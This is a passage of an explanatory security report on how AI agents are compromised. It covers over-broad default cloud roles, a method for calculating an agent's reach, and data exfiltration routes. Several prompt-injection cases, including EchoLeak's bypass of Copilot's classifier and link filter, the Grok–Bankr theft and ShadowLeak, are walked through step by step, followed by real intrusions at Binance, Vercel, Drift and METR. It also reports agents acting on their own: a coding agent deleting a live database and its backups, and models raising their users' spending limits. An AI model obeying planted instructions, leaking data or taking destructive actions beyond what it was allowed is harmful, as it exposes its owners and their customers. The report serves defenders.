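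Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. This answer is partly reasonable for Agent Engine, because anyone who can replace a program's code can generally use the account it runs under, and companies usually give developers permission to replace code. But a developer allowed to update one agent is not necessarily allowed to read every file in the project. The answer is even weaker for the Viewer role, which administrators give to people who are only supposed to view resources.

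### A default role on AWS

Unit 42 found a similar problem on AgentCore and described it in April 2026 in *Cracks in the Bedrock*. AWS's starter toolkit sets up an agent and automatically creates its execution role, but it wrote these roles with wildcards where specific resource names should have been. The permissions an agent needed for its own memory or software therefore applied to the memory and software of every agent in the account.

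Unit 42 showed how these permissions build on one another.

1. The agent's role allowed it to download any container image in the account. The researchers used it to download another agent's image.
2. In a file inside that image, they found the identifier of the other agent's memory store.
3. The role already allowed an agent to read and write any memory store in the account, provided that it knew the identifier. An attacker could therefore read the other agent's conversations with its users or plant false entries.

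The researchers carried out the first two steps and describe the third as something an attacker could then do. Before the download, only a hard-to-guess identifier had protected the memories, and such an identifier gives little protection once it is in a file that others can read.

The same roles also let an agent use every code interpreter in the account. A code interpreter runs code for agents, and on AgentCore it has its own execution role, so code that an agent sends to it runs with the interpreter's permissions. A hijacked agent with few permissions could look for an interpreter with more and run code through it. It could also call any other agent in the account, including ones with more permissions.

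AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation. How serious this is in practice depends on how many companies moved an agent from a trial into live use without replacing the role, and Unit 42 gives no figure for that.

The toolkit's roles may reach beyond the agents' own resources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the default role can include read access to all storage buckets in the account, full access to one of AWS's database services, and full access to the secrets in Secrets Manager, where companies store passwords and keys. An attacker with that access could read these credentials directly instead of searching files for them.

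### What an agent gets by default

It is hard for a provider to write a narrow default role because it can't know in advance which bucket or table a customer's agent will need. If the role is too narrow, the first deployment fails with an error. Unit 42 attributes the AWS roles to a preference for easy deployment.

Broad default permissions are worse when agents share an identity. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* describes three identity options for an agent on Agent Engine. By default, the agent runs under a service agent shared by all the agents in the project that use the default. The developer can instead choose a custom service account, which several agents may also share. The third option, which Google recommends, gives each agent its own identity.

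The per-agent identity starts with much less access. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, by default the agent can use the model and its own logs, metrics, chat sessions, memories and sandboxes. Storage buckets aren't on the list, so an administrator has to grant access to them. Each token also works only where the agent runs, which would have hindered Unit 42's researchers, who used theirs elsewhere. As with other tokens of this kind, the limit doesn't stop code in the agent's own environment from using the token. Developers can also switch off the limit, which Google strongly discourages.

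At Google's 2026 cloud conference, product director Abhishek Hemrajani announced in *What's new in IAM* that these identities were generally available for Agent Runtime, the new name for Agent Engine. Agents can still run under the shared service agent, the older arrangement, according to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, which uses the new name.

### Calculating an agent's reach

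The owner of an agent can work out its reach before anyone attacks it. The owner first lists everything the agent's identity can read. If any of that contains credentials for another identity, the owner adds that identity and everything it can read, and repeats this step until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, let I₀ be the set of identities whose credentials code on the agent's machine can obtain. Each round then gives a larger set:

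Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ ∪ {identities whose credentials an identity in Iₖ can read}

The calculation stops when a round adds no new identities (Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ). It always stops, because a company has a finite number of identities. The agent's reach is everything that the identities in the final set can read or change.

For the shop, I₀ contains two identities. One is the support agent's service account, and the other is the support mailbox, whose token the agent's program holds.

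1. The service account can read the order table and all 30 buckets, and the mailbox token opens the mailbox. One of the buckets holds the deployment key, so the shop's release software joins the set.
2. The release software can log in to 4 databases. Suppose that these hold customer and stock records but no credentials.
3. There are no new identities to add, so the calculation stops.

The reach is the order table, the mailbox, 30 buckets and 4 databases.

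Suppose an administrator replaces the project-wide role with permission to read only the order table and the bucket of help articles, which doesn't contain the key. The calculation then ends after the first round because there are no credentials to find. The comparison table adds two other cases, and the order table and the mailbox are within reach in all four.

| What the service account can read | Where the deployment key is | Buckets in reach | Databases in reach |
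|---|---|---:|---:|
| All 30 buckets | In one of the 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Only the help articles | In a different bucket | 1 | 0 |
| All 30 buckets | Not in any bucket | 30 | 0 |
| Only the help articles | Among the help articles | 1 | 4 |

Narrowing one role keeps an attacker out of 29 of the 30 buckets and all 4 databases. Moving the key out of storage protects the databases but leaves all 30 buckets open. In the last case, the service account can read only one bucket and its permissions look almost ideal, but an attacker can still get into all 4 databases.

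One more credential can greatly extend the agent's reach. If one of the 4 databases held an administrator's key to the company's cloud, another round would add everything the administrator can use. Full access to Secrets Manager would have a similar effect, because the first round would then add every identity whose password or key the company stores there.

An attacker can also gain an identity without reading its credentials. The AgentCore agents could use a code interpreter's permissions without seeing its credentials, and Shparaga and Hasson gained an account's permissions by changing the code that ran under it. A full calculation therefore also includes any identity whose tokens the attacker is allowed to request or whose code they can run or alter. If the shop's service account could write to the bucket that the release software loads its scripts from, an attacker could alter a script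 and act as the release software without finding the key.

The result can be too high because the attacker has to find the key among the files, the key may have expired, and a database may accept connections only from the shop's own network. Scopes can also block a step that the permissions allow, as they did on Ray. The result can also be too low, because the calculation includes only the credentials that the owner knows about. Google Cloud's instructions for listing a deployed agent's roles cover the start of the first round. To finish that round, the shop would have to search its files for keys and the mailbox for any passwords employees have emailed each other.

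Google has also introduced principal access boundaries, which limit the resources an agent can access, whatever its roles allow. Hemrajani announced them for agent identities as a preview. If the shop gave its agent an agent identity and drew the boundary around its 30 buckets, the agent itself couldn't open the 4 databases. An attacker could still copy the deployment key from a bucket and log in to the databases as the release software, which the agent's boundary doesn't restrict. To prevent this, the boundary would have to exclude the bucket that holds the key.

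## How does the data leave, and what else can be damaged?

An attacker who can read the shop's orders through its agent still has to move them to a place the attacker controls, a step called exfiltration. A hijacked agent can usually do this through one of the routes its owner has already opened for ordinary work.

### Permitted ways out

The shop's agent sends email all day, so 20 stolen orders can leave in a message that looks like any other reply. An agent that can't send messages may still be able to write somewhere the attacker can read. The GitHub demonstration used a public pull request, and the Supabase demonstration used a support ticket. The agent could also use a shared document if the attacker has access to it, or a commit (a saved change to a project's files) if the project is public. The attacker collects the data later, and the agent never has to contact an unfamiliar address.

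A web address can carry data too. When a program requests an address, the server usually records all of it, including any text after the site's name. A hijacked agent can write an address on the attacker's site that ends with a customer's name and order details, and opening it sends those details to the attacker. Common browsers accept addresses of about 2,000 characters, enough for 20 orders at 100 characters each.

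Many apps load an image as soon as they display an answer that refers to one, so an image can leak data without the click that a link usually needs. Chat services such as Slack and Discord also fetch any address that appears in a conversation to show a title and a preview. As Willison (2024) points out, an agent that posts a link there can leak data without a click. Automatic loading could also defeat the shop's plan to have the agent write drafts for an employee to send. If the page that shows the drafts loads images, the data leaves when the employee opens a draft to check it.

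Data can leave when a computer only looks up a site's name. Before connecting, the computer asks the domain name system (DNS) where to find the site, and this query can reach a server that the site's owner runs. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that attackers could get data out of ChatGPT in such queries, according to the AI security company Lakera. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

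### Why filters miss them

A malware scanner won't catch an email with 20 orders in it, because the email contains no harmful code. A filter for unknown destinations doesn't suit the shop either, since its agent writes to new customers every day. Even if a company can keep a list of approved sites, some of those sites may forward requests elsewhere, or let anyone open an account and receive data there.

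Many companies also use data-loss prevention software, which searches outgoing traffic for patterns such as card numbers. Zhang and Jiang note that it misses data that is confidential only because of its context. An order number and a postcode are harmless in a reply to the customer who placed the order, but may not be in a message to someone else. Tool monitors record the call but not whether anyone authorised it. Software that looks for unusual behaviour needs examples of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have.

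The traffic may also bypass the company's monitoring. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's computers. The attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests.

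### EchoLeak

Two attacks from 2024 came close to leaking data without any action by the victim, but the victim still had to click a link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed that a post in a public Slack channel could make Slack AI put a key from someone's private channel into a link. Slack then fixed the flaw, according to Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* explains how the researcher Johann Rehberger got Microsoft 365 Copilot to hide the text of a user's emails in a link as invisible characters.

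An attack using EchoLeak needed no click from the user. Researchers at Aim Security found this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

1. The attacker sent an employee one email. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers phrased theirs as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The classifier let the email through.
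2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. The email covered many common office topics, so Copilot's search was likely to find it and put it in the model's context with the company's own documents.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive detail in its context and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
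4. The employee's app tried to load the image. It accepted images only from a list of approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on that list, which fetched outside pages on request. The attacker's server then received the address with the data in it.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite the message that had caused the leak. Only information in Copilot's context could leak, such as the chat history and the documents it had fetched. The attack would have failed against an employee who never used Copilot.

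According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot had no tool for sending email. Displaying an answer was still enough to give it a way to send data out, which is part of the lethal trifecta. An owner who checks only the list of tools would miss that route.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The two companies disclosed it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the less common form of link from incoming outside content. This blocks the route the researchers used, but the model still receives outsiders' text alongside internal documents unless a company restricts this. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's National Vulnerability Database is 7.5.

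Researchers carried out the EchoLeak attack and Microsoft found no affected customers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they call it the first known case in which an attacker turned prompt injection into real data theft from a live product. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products. In 2023, Bing Chat loaded images without a click until Microsoft fixed the flaw, which Rehberger had reported. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or limited what the attacker could take.

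The Hacker News (2026) reported in November that one malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations and stored memories from Meta's assistant Muse.

### Eight kinds of harm to the owner

Zhang and Jiang sort the harm an agent can do to its owner into eight categories. Some of the shop examples assume the agent has more tools than it does now.

| Category | What the agent does | Example in the shop |
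|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Gives away passwords, keys or tokens | Emails the deployment key to a stranger |
| Infrastructure exposure | Reveals or loosens technical defences | Opens a storage bucket to the public |
| Privacy exposure | Sends personal or confidential data to the wrong people | Sends one customer's address to another |
| Inner circle leak | Reveals sensitive business relationships | Tells a supplier what its rival charges |
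| Asset destruction | Deletes or corrupts data for good | Wipes the order table |
| Exfiltration via tools | Uses a permitted tool to carry data out | Hides orders in an image address |
| Hijacking | Keeps working for an attacker | Follows a planted memory in every session |
| Unauthorised autonomy | Takes a serious step without approval | Pays a refund that nobody agreed to |

The categories overlap because some describe a loss and others describe how it happens. EchoLeak was both a privacy exposure and exfiltration through a permitted function, so it would appear twice in a count of incidents by category.

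Some categories of harm are much harder to detect than others. Zhang and Jiang tested their safety system, which judges each action before the agent takes it, on 300 harmful scenarios. It caught every credential leak, infrastructure exposure and privacy exposure, but only 64.3% of asset destruction, 57.1% of exfiltration via tools and 43.3% of hijackings. A further check on file contents and sequences of tool calls raised detection of hijackings to 93.3% but didn't improve the others. One of the researchers wrote and labelled the scenarios after tuning the system, so the rates are probably too high, and the gaps between categories are more informative.

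### Lost data, payments and backdoors

On 24 April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to a test environment. Its token had broad permissions that also covered the live system. Railway's interface didn't require confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. The company restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

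This account comes mainly from the founder, Jer Crane, and from an explanation the model wrote at his request. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did. But the broad token and the missing confirmation would have been just as useful to an attacker who had hijacked the agent.

Altered records can be worse than deleted ones because people may not notice them right away. If the shop let its agent change delivery addresses, a hijacked agent could redirect ten parcels, and the order table would record ten valid updates. The shop might not find out until customers complained. Restoring a backup from before the attack would also undo every legitimate change made since.

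Some attackers try to get agents to pay them. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes two websites that the security company Zscaler found. One claimed to offer a software library and contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, for paying a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the amounts between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received money, but never the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that a real user's agent had paid.

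Spending limits may also fail. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to raise the limits, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A limit protects the user only if the agent cannot change it.

In May 2026, an attacker stole about $200,000 in cryptocurrency. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* explains that a service called Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each account on the social network X that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply that contained a transfer order addressed to Bankr's bot. Grok only wrote text, but Bankr's bot had the authority to transfer funds and carried out the order. Bankr had once blocked orders in Grok's replies but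 hadn't carried that block over to the latest version of its bot. Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the funds had come back.

A hijacked coding agent can also leave a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. It might remove a login check or add the attacker's key to the keys a server accepts. The attacker could then return even after the owner had switched the agent off and cleared its memory. Zhang and Jiang's system missed 4 of the 60 hijackings even with the extra check, and these involved planting either a server key or database commands in files. Zhang and Jiang also describe AI-written access rules so broad that they expose live databases. A careless agent can write the same rule as a hijacked one, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether there was an attack.

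### Leaks without an attacker

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, and the count doesn't show how often agents fail. But individual cases show how an agent's ordinary work can expose data.

NordLayer, a network security company, reported two incidents in November 2026. In the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the project's instructions pointed the assistant to one access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords and credentials for the personnel and business-analysis systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its contents to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it collected all of the computer's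 environment variables (settings that programs read when they run), which exposed more passwords.

Tool results go back to the model, so they leave the owner's systems whenever an outside company runs the model. The passwords didn't become public, and the damage depends on how long the AI service keeps them and who can read them. The assistant eventually recognised the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. It had no memory of earlier sessions, so it could repeat the mistake in each new one. A tool that returned only the one token would have prevented the leak.

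In the other case, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the official MCP connection blocked access. The employee asked whether a new access token would work instead, and it did. The company had restricted the assistant's access through the MCP connection but had not stopped the employee from giving it access another way.

Agents can also publish secrets by accident. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command and not ask again, it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project's folder. Claude Code tries to keep this file out of commits, but this can fail, for instance when someone copies the project to another machine. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files,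 including administrator keys for cloud accounts. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with real secrets, Claude had co-written the commit that changed the file.

Software that scans code for secrets often misses passwords that developers typed into commands. It looks for the recognisable formats of keys, and a password can look like any other word.

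## Have real intrusions followed this chain?

Intruders look for exposed credentials like these, and several recent intrusions passed through an AI product. Four cases have enough published detail to trace each step. The victims were Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange; Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies; hundreds of firms that used a sales chat agent called Drift; and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. None of the attacks went directly from agent to tool, identity, cloud and data. Binance comes closest, though the attackers started on an employee's laptop.

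### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Binance published a preliminary report five days after the theft. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* quotes from it at length and gives this sequence:

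1. In June, an engineer who helped run the wallet systems went looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that Mac users install other software with. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
2. In September, a fake recruiter approached a different engineer through a genuine job site. After two interviews, one of them with the supposed CEO of an invented company, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software missed.
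3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the wallet-systems engineer they had targeted in June. On it they found a token for deploying containers, the packaged programs that run on a company's servers.
4. On 29 October, they used that engineer's credentials to log in to the other engineer's computer, deployed a container and ran a malicious script. This gave them access to the internal service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets.

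The published accounts are vaguest about the AI tool. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but the passages news outlets quote don't explain what the tool was for, whether it was an agent or how the attackers abused it. They could have typed requests into it as the employee, altered its software or taken credentials it held. Only the first would involve the model, and it wouldn't necessarily require deceiving it.

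Some news reports go further than Binance did. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers exploited a flaw in the tool, but Binance's quoted words don't support that. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) says they used the tool to take over the two engineers' wallets, while The Block (2026) says they took over the engineers' devices. The Block's account is more likely, because the attackers later found a token on one of the computers and logged in to the other.

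Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new thing about the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." That seems right, but it's unclear how much the tool mattered. It only saved the attackers time if they could have got from the first computer to the other two by ordinary means, but if it had access that the job-seeking engineer lacked, it made the theft possible.

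The deployment token's role is clearer. With it, the attackers could run their own program inside Binance's systems, where the signing service would respond to it. They could then start transfers "outside the normal withdrawal process", according to a Binance statement quoted in The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*. The shop's deployment key would give an attacker the same kind of access.

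The attackers emptied five online wallets of 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). On the Ethereum network, they had used the signing service to give their own program permission to move funds out of a Binance wallet, and Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that they could still transfer money after Binance halted withdrawals. Binance couldn't revoke the permission at once because the wallet had no single private key to do it with, according to The Geek's *Как хакеры украли $6,3 млрд в криптовалюте*. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports, and Binance removed the permission the next day.

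Most of what limited the loss happened after the theft. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance covered its customers' losses from its own funds. It also rebuilt the AI tool and hired three outside firms to review its security. iProUP's *Binance alerta por los hackeos con IA* names them as Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. The reviews may show what the attackers did with the tool, but as of early December Binance had not said when they would be finished, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026).

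### Vercel, April 2026

A Vercel employee had connected a work Google account to Context.ai, an outside AI tool, and given it broad access. Context.ai therefore held a token for the account, which a thief could use without attacking a model.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline and marks which parts are confirmed. The intrusion began at Context.ai in about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected an employee's computer, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. In March, the attackers used data the malware had collected to enter Context.ai's Amazon cloud account and copy the tokens of many users, including the Vercel employee's.

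According to Vercel (2026), the attackers then took over the employee's Google account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. From there they moved into Vercel's internal systems, listed customers' environment variables and decrypted some of them. These settings often contain database passwords and keys for other services. Vercel hasn't explained exactly how the attackers got from the Google account to its internal systems.

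From Vercel's side, the attack therefore began at the identity link. Neither company has described the attackers deceiving a model at any stage. Context.ai mattered because it stored tokens that gave access to other people's accounts. Its security team had detected and stopped the break-in at Amazon in March, but didn't realise the tokens had been stolen until Vercel investigated.

Vercel limited the damage by letting customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The attackers got only variables without that mark. But the mark was off by default, so developers had to set it for each password or key. Vercel first found a limited subset of affected customers and later a few more. It told them to replace each stolen password, because the password would still open its database even if they deleted their projects.

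Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 credentials on Vercel. Each working credential could add another identity to the reach calculation. The attackers read only some customers' projects, and nobody has published a count of the credentials they took or used. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned it about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. If that is correct, somebody had exposed or used at least one stolen credential before Vercel's customers knew to replace theirs.

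### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

A similar theft of tokens at Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, affected far more firms. Salesloft's Drift product included an AI chat agent, and customers connected Drift to the Salesforce accounts where they kept records of their own clients. *The Trust Cascade* (2026), the threat-intelligence company CYFIRMA's study of four attacks, traces how the intruder used those connections.

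From about March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from its code repositories and set up automated tasks. From there, the intruder reached Drift's Amazon cloud account, which held the access and refresh tokens for customers' connections. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used those tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The tokens worked without a second login factor because each customer had already authorised Drift.

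Once inside, the intruder copied records of clients, contacts, sales and support cases and searched them for credentials. People paste passwords and keys into support cases, so the records could give access to systems that had no connection to Drift. This search was the second round of the reach calculation, and the intruder carried it out on hundreds of companies. At one of them, the internet services company Cloudflare, the main export took about three minutes. The intruder then tried to hide the export by deleting the job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

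Salesloft's customers could hardly have detected the attack from their own records, because Drift appeared to be reading Salesforce as usual. Only someone comparing many customers' records would have noticed the pattern. The attack began in Salesloft's code repository and moved to its cloud, but for the customers it began at the identity stage. The intruder never targeted the chat agent's model. A calendar or marketing product that stored the same tokens would have exposed the same data, so the case is better evidence of the danger of storing many tokens in one place than of a danger specific to AI.

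Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens on 20 August, which closed that route but couldn't recover the stolen data. According to CYFIRMA, at least 31 organisations have each disclosed later effects. In one case, extortionists combined data reportedly from Drift with data from another theft and threatened to publish it. Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks the original intruder as UNC6395 and says it hasn't determined their origin or motive, while the security company AppOmni suspects a Chinese state group.

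### METR, March 2026

The attack on METR began at the agent. One of its researchers ran agents on a personally rented Amazon machine and controlled them through a web page meant to admit only people who logged in with Google. METR (2026) explains that the application was "vibe-coded", meaning that the researcher had relied on AI to write it. A flaw silently switched off the login check, so the application "failed open" and admitted everyone for several days.

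METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of new websites for AI projects that might contain keys. The attacker asked an agent for the static API key it used to connect to its model provider, and obtained the key. The attacker also added their own login key to the machine so that they could return. Over the next three weeks, they used the stolen API key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits.

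METR describes no hidden instructions or trick wording, so there is little reason to say the attacker deceived the model. Whoever opened the page took the place of the agent's owner. A model trained never to print a credential might have refused, but refusing probably wouldn't have protected the credential for long, because someone who can add a login key to a machine can usually read its files too.

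The loss went unnoticed partly because METR's normal work looks like abuse. It runs large evaluations that use huge numbers of tokens and produce many odd errors, and not all users could see on its usage dashboard which requests the provider had refused for exceeding its limits. The model's developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to check, and METR couldn't put a spending limit on the key. Once staff realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine, revoked the researcher's access and replaced the credentials.

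METR had separated its data and credentials by sensitivity, which limited what the attacker could reach. The researcher had no access to confidential information or unreleased models, and the stolen key worked only for public ones. METR and an outside security firm found no further compromise. In May 2026, other attackers probed METR's public systems, and a weakness in one system could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. The database holding that data was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had accidentally put some sensitive model output in it. METR found no sign that the attackers discovered the weakness. Even so, an estimate of an attacker's reach based on the database's intended contents would have been too low.

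Model keys are worth stealing because the owner is billed for their use. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a seller on a criminal forum offering a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. In October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that manages users' keys for several model providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports charges to users ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. As of 20 October, OpenCode hadn't disclosed how the attackers got in.

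### The four cases compared

| Intrusion | Where attackers got in | What they crossed next | Did they deceive a model? | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Engineers' computers | AI tool, deployment token, signing service | Unknown | Binance and partners froze about 45% of the money |
| Vercel | A computer at Context.ai | Context.ai's cloud, Google token, Vercel's systems, customers' settings | No | Customers had marked some settings as sensitive |
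| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account | Drift's cloud, customers' tokens, Salesforce records | No | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens |
| METR | An agent's open control page | Model key, paid use of models | No trick reported; the attacker asked for the key | The key worked only for public models |

None of these intrusions is known to have begun with instructions hidden in an email or web page, although researchers have shown many times that such an attack can work. The Bankr theft in May 2026 did start with text, but Grok, the model that read it, had no authority over the money. CYFIRMA wrote in August 2026 that it hadn't identified a confirmed real attack through poisoned agent memory or poisoned documents that an agent retrieves.

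Prompt injection could be rarer than token theft in real intrusions, or just harder to recognise. Stolen tokens and malware leave traces that investigators know how to look for, such as a login from an unfamiliar address or a malicious file. A hijacked agent leaves only requests under its usual account, so unless the owner keeps the text that the agent read, an investigator may conclude that the model made a mistake.

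### How far the reports and surveys can be trusted

Cases become public for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Binance could hardly have hidden the theft of $6.34 billion from wallets whose transactions anyone can view. METR chose to publish an incident in which, as far as it knows, nothing confidential leaked, and many organisations would have kept quiet. Nobody knows how many organisations have similar agents or connected AI tools and weren't breached, so the cases can't give a rate. CYFIRMA calls this the denominator problem. The Drift case shows that one theft can affect 700 organisations, but not how often such thefts occur.

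Victims also describe their own failures, and would usually rather blame a clever attacker than a careless employee. Binance called the malware from the fake interview "0-day malware", though "0-day" refers to flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann replied that there is no such thing as 0-day malware, and that two employees had been persuaded to download and run malware. Vercel called its attacker "highly sophisticated", although the attack began with off-the-shelf malware at a supplier and succeeded because passwords were readable by default. Vercel may still be right, since a skilled attacker can use simple methods. METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing, and made minor wording changes in response.

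Outside investigators make mistakes too. Trend Micro first dated the break-in at Context.ai to June 2024, implying that the attackers had access for 22 months, and overstated how many customers were exposed. It later corrected the date to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. Criminals' claims also need checking. Someone using the name of a well-known hacking group offered what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million, and no outlet has verified the claim.

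Surveys reach organisations that never publish an incident, but their questions are less precise. CYFIRMA cites one from February 2026 in which 88% of organisations reported a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an AI agent. The survey had a commercial sponsor, and respondents had no common definition of a suspected incident, so one company might count an agent that sent a file to the wrong colleague while another might count only thefts. The figure doesn't show that most companies have had an agent hijacked.

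Surveys of missing controls are somewhat more useful, because a manager is more likely to know whether the company has a policy than whether it has had an unnoticed theft. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Oasis that CYFIRMA cites, 78% of organisations had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Of the 306 security executives Okta surveyed in six markets, only 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could centrally control what the agents access, and 45% that they could authorise what each one may do. A company that can't list its agents can't know how many have been hijacked, so the incident figures could be too low.

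Analyzing software avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what managers say. One study, also cited by CYFIRMA, examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 53% relied on static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The attacker took a static model-provider key from METR's agent. But many open-source servers are experiments that no company runs, so the percentages may be quite different among servers with access to valuable data.

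### Whether the links have an order

CYFIRMA argues that these attacks have no fixed order. It describes a graph of connected accounts, credentials, permissions and systems, rather than a sequence in which an attacker takes an identity, then an agent, then the data. An attacker can enter through a stolen token, a breached supplier, a manipulated prompt or a poisoned tool, and reach similar data by different paths.

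CYFIRMA's best support for this is EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which began at the agent and involved no stolen credential. But EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and CYFIRMA included it as an exception to its rule for choosing cases. The METR case, which isn't among CYFIRMA's four, is better evidence because a real attacker entered through an agent and then took a credential. In the Binance case, the path doubled back. The attackers went from a laptop to an AI tool, then to other laptops, and only then to the token that let them into the servers.

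The order of the steps is still partly fixed, however. In all four real cases, the attackers had to obtain a credential before they could reach their target, whether that was a wallet, a customer's password, a sales record or paid use of a model. The EchoLeak attack didn't require this step because Copilot already had permission to read the employee's files. An attacker therefore either obtains a credential or controls a program that already uses one. The steps before that point can vary widely, and after it the credential's permissions usually limit what the attacker can do.

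CYFIRMA uses its graph to organise cases and doesn't assign probabilities or try to estimate which path is most common. Its selection rule would make any such estimate unreliable, because an incident needed at least two of three features to qualify: a compromised identity or permission, an AI agent or automated service, and data theft. A collection chosen this way will show identities and AI products connected, even if most thefts involve only one of them.

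The argument does change how an owner should calculate reach. The shop's calculation started from the identities that code on the agent's own machine could use. If they had done the same for their own agents, Vercel could have missed the token at Context.ai, and Salesloft's customers could have missed the tokens in Drift's cloud account. The shop would need to repeat the calculation from each place that stores one of its credentials, including employees' laptops and suppliers' systems. If the supplier of its parcel-tracking tool also held a token for the support mailbox, a break-in at the supplier would expose customers' mail.

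## How does this differ from a traditional cloud intrusion?

Cloud intruders needed credentials long before companies used AI agents. One of the best-documented cases is the 2019 breach of Capital One, a US bank.

### Capital One, step by step

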